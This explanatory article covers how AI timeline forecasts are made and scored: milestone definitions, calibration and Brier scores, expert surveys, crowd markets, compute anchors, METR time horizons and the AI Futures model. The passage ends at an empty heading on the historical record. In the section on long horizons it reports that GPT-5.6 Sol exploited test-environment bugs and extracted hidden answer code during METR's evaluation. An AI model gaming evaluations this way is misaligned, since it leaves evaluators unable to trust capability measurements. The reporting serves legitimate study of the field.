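# How well calibrated are forecasts of AI timelines, and can planning change the outcomes they predict?

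## What does an AI timeline forecast claim, and what would make it well calibrated?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Such forecasts come from surveys of AI researchers, from forecasting platforms, from small research groups that build mathematical models, and from the heads of AI companies, who tend to give theirs in interviews. Governments use them to decide how soon they need rules, and investors use them to decide how many data centres to pay for. The milestone most people have in mind is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most or all mental work at least as well as people do, though forecasters disagree a good deal about what should count.

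On 10 November 2026, for example, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will likely arrive in 2027. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*. By SAR they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.

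This forecast has a milestone, a probability tied to a date, and a condition, and a reader needs all three to know what would count against it. The probability is imprecise, since "likely" could mean 55% or 90%, and 35–65% includes values above and below 50%. The commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, disagreed with the group and put SAR in 2027 at slightly under 50%. If the group means 55% and Zvi means 45%, whatever happens in 2027 would give little evidence of who was right.

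A more useful forecast gives the probability $F(t)$ that the milestone has arrived by each date $t$. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, one of the AI Futures Project forecasters, estimated $F(t)$ for the Automated Coder (AC), a milestone in the automation of programming. He gave 60% for January 2030 and 80% for January 2035, which left 20% for the five years in between and 20% for some later date or never. The group's model had produced 70% and nearly 90% for the same two dates, which he thought too confident.

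A forecast's conditions matter as much as its numbers. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) explicitly assumes no large catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves, and no significant disruption of supply chains. The AI Futures Project did not always keep to these conditions, and in the August update it admitted that it had been unclear about what it was forecasting. Its supplementary notes implied that the dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns, while some authors had assumed that they did not. It now forecasts what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

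The difference can be large. If $A$ is the milestone arriving by some date and $C$ is the condition, then

$$P(A) = P(A \mid C)\,P(C) + P(A \mid \text{not } C)\,(1 - P(C)).$$

Suppose a forecaster thinks an AI milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by a given date if nobody substantially slows AI down, and a 10% chance if somebody does. If she also thinks there is a 70% chance that nobody will, her overall probability is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45%. A newspaper that reports her forecast as 60% without the condition misstates her view. If a substantial slowdown does happen, the 60% forecast can't be scored. Someone therefore has to judge whether a slowdown was substantial, preferably before anyone knows whether the milestone arrived by the date.

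### What the milestones mean

"AGI by 2030" can mean several different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, collects eight definitions of AGI. They range from AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level to AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

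Sarma and colleagues also distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it spreads into widely used products, and when it measurably affects jobs, productivity or security. When American factories took up electricity, productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software can spread much faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the lag for AI may be shorter. Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will first exist, while economists usually forecast its economic effects, so "AGI by 2030" and "no major labor impact until 2045" may both be right.

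A single term can also have more than one definition. Expert surveys use the milestone of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Sarma and colleagues describe it in one place as machines outperforming humans at every task, and in another as machines doing most human professions as well as a typical person, which is a far lower bar.

Small changes in wording also affect the answers people give. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing. Their combined answer was 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the survey. Asked when every occupation could be automated, the researchers gave 2098. This is odd, because occupations are made of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation. Slow adoption doesn't obviously explain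 the gap, since the question as Portfolio reports it is about what machines could do. AI Impacts says it is not sure why the answers differ.

Company leaders use their own definitions of AGI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, as Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reported in October. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he proposes testing for it by training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted "AGI 2027" in the same month without defining AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), compares this prediction with that of an expert panel whose median date is 2050. In Lee's summary, the panel's AGI must outperform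 a professional in the top 10% at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The 23-year gap may reflect different views about AI or different ideas of AGI, and nobody can tell how much each contributes without a definition from the first forecaster.

The forecasts of 2025 and 2026 mostly use narrower milestones:

| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
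| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather keep the AI than a team of the best human researchers working without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all mental tasks |

AC and SAR are both defined by what a company would prefer. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines AC by a choice between firing the engineers and giving up the AI. A company is unlikely to face exactly that choice, so somebody will have to judge, perhaps months later, that AC has been reached. The definition of SAR has also changed. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defined it as an AI that could do the job of the best human AI researcher, with no reference to what a company would give up to keep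 it. Comparing SAR dates from 2025 and 2026 therefore requires checking which definition each one uses.

Forecasters often build on the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The evaluation organisation METR publishes the best-known series of these measurements. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the series describes benchmark tasks and greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can handle. Forecasting that a time horizon will reach one month is therefore different from forecasting that AI will do a month of a researcher's job.

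### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as her stated probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events to which she gives a 70% probability should happen. Sharpness is a separate quality that describes how close her probabilities are to 0% or 100% or, for dates, how narrow her ranges are.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being informative. Suppose two forecasters answer a long list of yes-or-no questions about events, half of which happen. One always says 50%. The other says 90% for half of the events and 10% for the rest, and the outcome she considers more likely occurs nine times in ten. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second distinguishes likely events from unlikely ones.

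The usual way to put a number on this is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. The first forecaster is off by 0.5 every time and scores 0.25. The second is off by 0.1 nine times in ten and by 0.9 one time in ten, and scores 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09.

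A little algebra explains why the score rewards both qualities. If events of some kind happen with frequency $q$ and the forecaster says $p$, her average score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The term $(p-q)^2$ is the penalty for bad calibration. It is zero when the forecaster states the true frequency, so she gains nothing by exaggerating or hedging. The term $q(1-q)$ remains even then, but it shrinks as she gets better at sorting events into near-certain and near-impossible ones. Without that skill, extreme forecasts can hurt her score. If she says 90% or 10% but leans the right way only six times in ten, she scores 0.33, which is worse than always saying 50%.

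The logarithmic score is the main alternative:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,o_i \ln p_i + (1-o_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\big].$$

The two calibrated forecasters get log scores of 0.69 and 0.33, and lower is again better. In practice, the log and Brier scores differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If an event happens that a forecaster had put at 4%, her Brier score for it is 0.92 and her log score is 3.2. Had she said 0.1%, her Brier score would hardly change, because it can't exceed 1, but her log score would more than double to 6.9.

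In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by at least 1.7 times by November. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the speedup had reached 1.7 times. If that estimate is right, the model missed badly. But it is their own reading of METR's estimates, and METR would not have been surprised by a total speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, with AI responsible for only part of it. The outcome is too uncertain to score the forecast precisely.

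Date forecasts are usually tested with each forecaster's 80% interval, which runs from the date by which she gives a 10% chance of arrival to the date by which she gives a 90% chance. If the forecasts are well calibrated, the outcome should fall inside the interval about 80% of the time over many forecasts. AI 2027, for instance, gave a 15% chance that a superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). If not, it estimated that human researchers without AI help would need a median of 4 years to get from one to the other, with an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years.

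Counting how often outcomes fall inside forecast intervals tests calibration but ignores sharpness, so scorers can also penalize width. A standard score for an 80% interval, where lower is better, adds its width in years to ten times the number of years by which the outcome falls outside it. If an event arrives in 2036, a cautious interval of 2027–2050 scores 23, while an interval of 2028–2034 scores 26, with 6 for its width and 20 for missing by two years. If the event had arrived in 2033, the narrow interval would have scored 6 and the wide one still 23.

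### How much a few outcomes can show

All of this presumes a long list of outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives ten independent events an 80% chance each, and 80% is exactly right. The chance that six or fewer happen is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{6}\binom{10}{k}\,0.8^{k}\,0.2^{10-k} \approx 0.12.$$

If a forecaster correctly gives each of ten independent events an 80% chance, six or fewer will happen about one time in eight, making the forecaster look overconfident. If the true chance is only 60%, eight or more will still happen about 17% of the time, and the forecaster will not look overconfident despite being so. Such errors are much less likely with a hundred events. If the true chance is 80%, sixty or fewer will happen less than once in 100,000 tries.

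Calibration is harder to test on AI milestones than this calculation suggests, because the milestones are not independent. If progress is faster than expected, AC, SAR and TED-AI will probably all come early, so three correct forecasts would be closer to one independent test than to three. Forecasts of the most important milestones also can't be scored yet, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

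A forecaster's median is the date by which they give a 50% chance of arrival, and its accuracy alone doesn't show whether they are well calibrated. Two people might both give 2030, one with an 80% interval of 2029–2031 and the other with 2027–2060. If the event comes in 2030, both medians are exactly right, but we still don't know whether either interval was sensible. Forecasters also revise their medians. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the group's forecasters, moved his median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. If AC arrives in 2028, grading only the later forecast would make him look more accurate than he was, so a fair test scores each forecast for the time he held it.

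Tallies of hits and misses are also an incomplete measure of calibration. The State of AI Report ends each year with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and publicly grades them a year later. Of the 69 predictions graded so far, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if each partial hit counts as half.

We can't tell whether those predictions were well calibrated, because the tally doesn't include probabilities. If the forecasters gave each prediction a 50% chance, they should have expected 34 or 35 hits, and 33 is about right. If they gave each one 80%, they should have expected 55 and were badly overconfident. If they gave each one 20%, their probabilities were much too low.

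The State of AI Report argues that a coin flip is the wrong benchmark because most of its predictions concern unusual events, such as one particular acquisition collapsing. This is a fair point about skill, since a 48% hit rate would be impressive for events that normally happen one time in ten, but no one has recorded the normal rate for these events. The same people also choose and grade the predictions, and partial hits leave them some room for judgment. The hit rate for the 2025 predictions is 20% without partial hits and 45% with them. The results by topic rest on even fewer predictions, with only four behind the 38% for geopolitics.

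Stating probabilities would also have made the misses more informative, since the authors put many of them down to timing. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war. They marked it a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. A forecast of "30% within a year, 80% within five" would have scored well on the five-year prediction and lost little on the one-year prediction.

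A further difficulty is that a forecast can be reflexive, meaning that publishing it can change the chance of the event it predicts. Lifland and colleagues published their 2027 date together with a call to pause or slow the development of the most advanced AI. If AI companies followed that call because they believed the forecast, SAR might well not arrive in 2027.

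## How are the dates produced?

Lifland and colleagues reached their 2027 date by comparing several simple extrapolations with a computer simulation, then deciding how much to trust each. Most published dates come from simpler methods, such as surveying AI researchers, pooling volunteers' guesses, estimating how much computing power a milestone needs, or extending a trend line.

### Expert surveys and panels

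AI Impacts runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers. Katja Grace and colleagues reported one of them in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). They wrote to people who had recently published in leading AI venues, and 2,778 answered. Some gave the years by which they thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, while others gave the probability that it would arrive by each of three set dates. All of them were told to assume that science continues without major disruption.

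Three answers don't make a complete forecast, so the researchers fitted a smooth curve $F_i(t)$ to each person's three points. They then averaged the curves of all $n$ respondents:

$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t).$$

The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. Sarma and colleagues note that it was 2047, 13 years sooner than in a survey a year earlier. The date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

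An average can hide strong disagreement. Suppose half the respondents give HLMI a 95% chance of arriving by 2035 and the other half give it 5%. The average is 50%, so the headline date is 2035, although no respondent thinks the chance is close to 50%. If a few more sceptics had replied, the date might have been a decade or more later. It's also unclear how much the respondents' expertise improves their forecasts, since building AI systems and predicting how fast the whole field will progress are different skills.

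The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same experts repeatedly and puts many of the same questions to superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Because the panel stays largely the same, changes in its answers mostly reflect people changing their minds, whereas changes between AI Impacts surveys may also reflect differences in who replied.

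*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median AGI date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. A forecaster who held both of the experts' median views would give AGI a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of arriving by 2050, so her unconditional median would be later than 2050. Comparing the experts' 2050 with an earlier unconditional date from another source therefore understates the gap.

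### Crowd platforms

On Metaculus, a forecasting website, anyone can enter a probability distribution for the date of an event and revise it at any time. The site combines the entries into a median that gives more weight to recent ones. The forecast date also depends heavily on the detailed rules the site publishes for deciding when the event has happened. In July 2026 the crowd's median was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", which has to pass a set of mostly written tests. The median was October 2032 for the "first general AI system", which must also assemble a complicated model car, so part of the four-year gap reflects forecasts about robotics.

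Manifold is a market where traders use play money to buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the probability. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* collects questions from both sites. In late June 2026 it listed a 27% chance of AGI before 2028, 49% before 2030 and 57% before 2031, which puts the median early in 2030.

Each deadline is a separate question, and the answers don't fit together smoothly. The listed probability jumps from 68% before 2035 to 74% before 2036, then rises by only three points over the next four years. This is probably because some questions get less attention than others, and forecasters have little incentive to correct a small error in a question that won't resolve for ten years. It's hard to think of a reason why 2035 itself would be so special. Forecasters can also see each other's numbers, so a thousand entries may contain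 far fewer independent opinions.

### Compute-based models

Surveys and crowd forecasts give a date without showing how anyone arrived at it. Compute-based models include the steps, first estimating how much computing power (compute) it would take to train an AI system of a given ability, then when somebody could afford it.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote the most influential example, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She started with the human brain, which may perform the equivalent of roughly $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations a second, and assumed that running a transformative system would take about ten times as many.

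Training takes far more compute than running the finished system, and nobody knows how much more. Cotra used six biological comparisons, or anchors, to estimate the difference. The lifetime anchor is based on the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up. At $10^{15}$ operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 30 years, the total is $10^{24}$ operations. The evolution anchor is based on the computation in all the nervous systems that led to humans, about $10^{41}$ operations.

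Three more anchors use the observed behaviour of machine learning to estimate how much training a neural network would need if it took about as much computation to run as a brain. They differ in how long the system must act before it gets feedback on how well it did, from seconds to years. The genome anchor instead ties the size of the network to the amount of information in human DNA.

Cotra gave the three neural-network anchors a combined weight of 65%, the genome and evolution anchors 10% each, and the lifetime anchor 5%. She gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that none of these amounts of compute would be enough. The result is a probability distribution for $R$, the compute needed with 2020 algorithms.

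She then projected three trends. Better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, and the price of compute would halve about every two and a half. The largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, and spending would double every two years after that until it reached about 1% of US GDP. If $a$ is the halving time for algorithms, $S(t)$ the money available for one training run and $H(t)$ the operations that a dollar buys, the probability that transformative AI is affordable by year $t$ is

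$$F(t) = P\big(R \cdot 2^{-(t-2020)/a} \le S(t)\,H(t)\big).$$

The median came out at about 2050.

If both halving times are two and a half years, the three trends together multiply what a developer can afford by ten every 2.6 years. A thousandfold error in $R$ then moves the date by about eight years, or by more than twelve once spending reaches its ceiling. Errors that large are quite possible, because the anchors span 17 orders of magnitude.

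Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that the amount of computation the brain uses is almost no guide to how much a machine would need, because the machine would work differently. Birds and planes both fly, but that doesn't mean they need the same energy per kilogram. Cotra's defenders can reply that this is why she spread her probability over a huge range, but the centre of that range still comes from the biology.

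### METR's time horizon

Trend extrapolation starts from what AI systems can already do. METR measures or estimates how long a skilled person takes to do each of a range of tasks, mostly in software. It combined three sets of tasks because no single test is easy enough for the systems of 2019 and hard enough for those of 2025. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes one set of 66 single-step tasks that take software developers between 1 and 30 seconds, and another of research problems on which most experts make some progress in eight hours.

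METR then runs each AI system on the tasks and records how often it succeeds. As Witkin explains in *Against the METR graph*, METR fits a logistic curve to the results and reads off the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%. One way to write the curve is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k},$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $k$ describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

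The choice of a 50% success rate greatly affects the measured horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two horizons imply a $k$ of about 0.58, which gives Opus 4.5 about a 71% chance on a one-hour task and 28% on a 24-hour task. The 80% horizon is 3.4 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, so if horizons double every four months and the curve keeps its shape, the 80% horizon will take more than a year to reach today's 50% horizon. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50% a low bar and argues that success half the time has no bearing on reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI.

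METR plots the horizons of the leading systems against their release dates to get a trend. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so steady doubling appears as a straight line, and the slope gives the doubling time. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months, or growth of about 3.3 times a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an online commentary, reports that METR also noted a possible speed-up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, based on only six data points. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the commentary put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. In April, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland from 5.5 to 4.5.

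Which doubling time to use depends on why progress sped up. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from trial and error, accounts for a sizeable share of compute spending. A company can increase a small budget item tenfold fairly easily, but not once that item is a large part of the total. On this view, the four-month trend is partly a one-off gain. But if AI is itself speeding up research, even a four-month doubling time may be too long.

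### Why long horizons are hard to measure

METR needs tasks that a system fails as well as tasks it completes, because the failures show where its ability ends. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) points out that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR's best estimate for it was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

The next leading system, Claude Mythos Preview, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. One lucky success could therefore change the estimate a lot, so METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

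Cheating makes the problem worse. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the system sometimes exploited bugs in the test environment, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR estimated its time horizon at 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how those attempts were treated. The two figures are 4.6 doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. METR didn't consider either figure reliable.

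By September, METR (2026) was evaluating Claude Opus 5.5 on five separate tasks, including a race to train a small language model and a test of conceptual reasoning. In November it updated its main series, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and AI systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

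That unevenness is a problem for forecasting the automation of research from a software trend. Witkin lists other ways in which METR's original tasks were unrealistic. A computer can score all of them, none involves working with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. Naam finds that the horizon for real tasks inside OpenAI, measured at an 80% success rate, grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's trend implies. His comparison covers only a few months at one company, but it concerns the kind of work the forecasts are about.

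### One extrapolation, several dates

Suppose we accept METR's measurements and ask when AI will be able to complete a task that takes a person a month. If the horizon today is $h_0$, the target is $h^*$ and each doubling takes $d$ months, the wait is

$$T = d \,\log_2\!\left(\frac{h^*}{h_0}\right).$$

A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. METR measured a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That horizon would have to double 3.8 times to reach a one-month task and 7.4 times to reach a one-year task. The model's 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, which would have to double 7.2 times to reach one month.

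| Target | Doublings needed | If each takes 4 months | If each takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-month task, 50% success | 3.8 | May 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| One-month task, 80% success | 7.2 | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 |
| One-year task, 50% success | 7.4 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

The starting point is uncertain too. If the horizon doubles every four months, a true horizon of 5 hours in February 2026 means AI would reach 50% success on the one-month task in October 2027, while 66 hours would have put that date in July 2026. So the same measurement and method can produce dates from 2026 to 2030, even without counting uncertainty about whether a one-month software task is a good indicator of AGI.

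The doubling time may also change along the way. A person who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, so later doublings may come more easily than earlier ones. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last, the one-year task at 50% success arrives in late 2027 instead of mid-2028. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then finite:

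$$4\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = \frac{4}{1-0.9} = 40 \text{ months}.$$

The horizon would become infinite in June 2029, meaning the system could do tasks of any length. AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) has a segment on when this might happen. A 10% shortening would be very hard to detect in a few noisy measurements, but it changes the forecast a lot.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) combines trend extrapolation with a simulation of AI research. Its main quantity is effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. The forecasters estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder (AC) would need, then use the simulation to estimate when a leading company will have it.

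At first they used METR's time horizon to set the requirement for AC. How long a horizon AC requires is a matter of judgment. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate from three years to one, at 80% success, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles at a constant rate of once every four months, that change alone brings AC forward by about six months. Lifland and colleagues conceded in August that it isn't clear whether any finite horizon corresponds to AC. They also noted that people strongly disagree about whether doublings will keep getting faster.

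They therefore added two alternative anchors, AI company revenue and coding uplift. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, so an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. They prefer the uplift anchor, and they explain it with a simple model in which the excess over 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is $U_0$ today, AC needs $U_{AC}$, and the excess doubles every $d$ months, then AC arrives after

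$$T = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{U_{AC}-1}{U_0-1}\right)$$

months. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a requirement of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings or about 21 months, so AC arrives in May 2028.

Present uplift is an uncertain input. Anthropic employees put theirs at 4 in an April survey, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2. The employees may well have overestimated it, and METR thought its own result was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. If we keep Kokotajlo's other estimates, starting from 4 gives autumn 2027 and starting from 1.04 gives spring 2030.

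The doubling time depends on similar evidence. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about three and a half months because the latest system was above the company's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

All three anchors gave similar dates for AC, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. I would be more encouraged if three separate teams had chosen the inputs. Each forecaster weights the anchors and then adjusts the result by judgement. In August, Kokotajlo's median for AC was November 2027, with an 80% interval from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's was January 2030, with an interval from June 2027 to October 2070.

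The simulation also includes a feedback loop. AI speeds up research, research produces better AI, and better AI speeds up research further. In the model, AI first takes over coding and then develops research taste, meaning the skill of choosing good experiments. Suppose a milestone is four years away at the historical pace. If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast throughout, the wait is 2.4 years. If the speedup rises from 1.7 to 2.5, 4 and 6 over the four successive years' worth of progress, the wait is

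$$\frac{1}{1.7}+\frac{1}{2.5}+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{6} \approx 1.4 \text{ years}.$$

Small changes to the loop can move the date by years. The December 2025 version put full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group expected less help from AI before that point.

In November 2026 the forecasters got a direct estimate of the speedup from METR's 11-week study of Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes the findings. Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's systems had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Staff who used the best internal system said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The gap between these figures is a good reason not to treat a claim about productivity as a claim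 about progress, since research also takes compute and time for experiments.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues turned this into a speedup of 1.7 from AI. The 80% is difficult to check because, as Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it, including most of the evidence that METR found most convincing.

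The forecasters then ran their simulation with many combinations of assumptions and kept the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for SAR was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May, because this implied slower growth since then. Filtering the runs is a sensible way to learn from a surprise, but this outcome was very unlikely under the model, so the remaining runs may rely on odd combinations of assumptions.

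Simpler extrapolations gave later dates. Extending the recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027, the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation gave late 2027, and staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The forecasters weighed all of these when they settled on "likely" in 2027. However, most of the evidence is about one company, and some of it was reported by the company itself.

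### Scenarios

A scenario describes a path to the milestone as well as a date. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. They then discarded that draft and repeated the process. They drew on trend extrapolations, exercises in which people played governments and companies, and comments from experts. The published version has two endings, one in which the race between developers continues and one in which they slow down.

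Writing a forecast as a sequence of events exposes gaps that a probability curve can hide. If an AI company automates its research in March, the writers have to decide how many chips it has in April, what its government knows and whether a rival has stolen the system. A detailed story also makes many small predictions that people can check early. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) used the ones in AI 2027 to estimate how fast events were moving relative to that story.

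But every added detail makes the whole story less likely. For any two events $A$ and $B$,

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A) \le P(A).$$

If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. Readers tend to find a specific story more likely than a vague one because it is easier to imagine. The story's probability also shouldn't be treated as the milestone's, since AGI could arrive in 2027 by some other route even if nearly every detail of *AI 2027* turned out to be wrong.

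The year in the title also caused confusion. In a note added later, the authors explained that 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year and that their medians were somewhat later. The median falls after the mode when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 16% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and 8% to 2030, and spreads the rest over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2030, when the running total first passes 50%. Scott Alexander, a co-author, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers think of the story as an 80th-percentile fast case.

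### The latest forecasts

Company leaders usually give a date without publishing a method. In December 2025, Demis Hassabis said that AGI could still be five to ten years away. In October 2026 his forecast was two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. The late end of his range had moved from 2035 to 2029. He presumably knows things about Google's systems that outsiders don't, but nobody can check which of them changed his mind. He has also acknowledged that he uses some urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously.

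The table lists recent forecasts by method, most of them about different milestones.

| Method and forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | When made | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey: AI Impacts | HLMI | 50% by 2042 | Asked December 2024, published September 2026 | No major disruption to science |
| Expert survey: AI Impacts | Machines could automate every occupation | 50% by 2098 | Asked December 2024, published September 2026 | No major disruption to science |
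| Expert panel: LEAP | AI that outperforms top-10% professionals at non-physical work | Median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | April–May 2026 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Crowd: Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | Median August 2028 | July 2026 | None beyond the site's rules |
| Crowd: Metaculus | "First general AI system", including a robotics test | Median October 2032 | July 2026 | None beyond the site's rules |
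| Crowds: Metaculus and Manifold, collected by AI Digest | AGI, as each question defines it | 49% before 2030, 57% before 2031 | June 2026 | Vary by question |
| Compute-based models, as summarised by Sarma and colleagues | AGI, with varying definitions | Central estimates in the 2030s | Early 2026 | Vary by model |
| Trend extrapolation from METR's 12-hour reading | One-month software task at 50% success | May 2027 to spring 2028 | Reading for a February 2026 system | Constant doubling time of 4 to 7 months |
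| Model and judgement: Lifland and colleagues | AC | Medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 | August 2026 | Development as fast as technically feasible |
| Model and judgement: Lifland and colleagues | SAR | "Likely" in 2027 | November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Model and judgement: Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
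| Scenario: Kokotajlo and colleagues | AGI | 2027 as the most likely single year | April 2025 | One of many possible paths |
| Company leader: Demis Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | October 2026 | None stated |

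## What does the record since the 1950s show?

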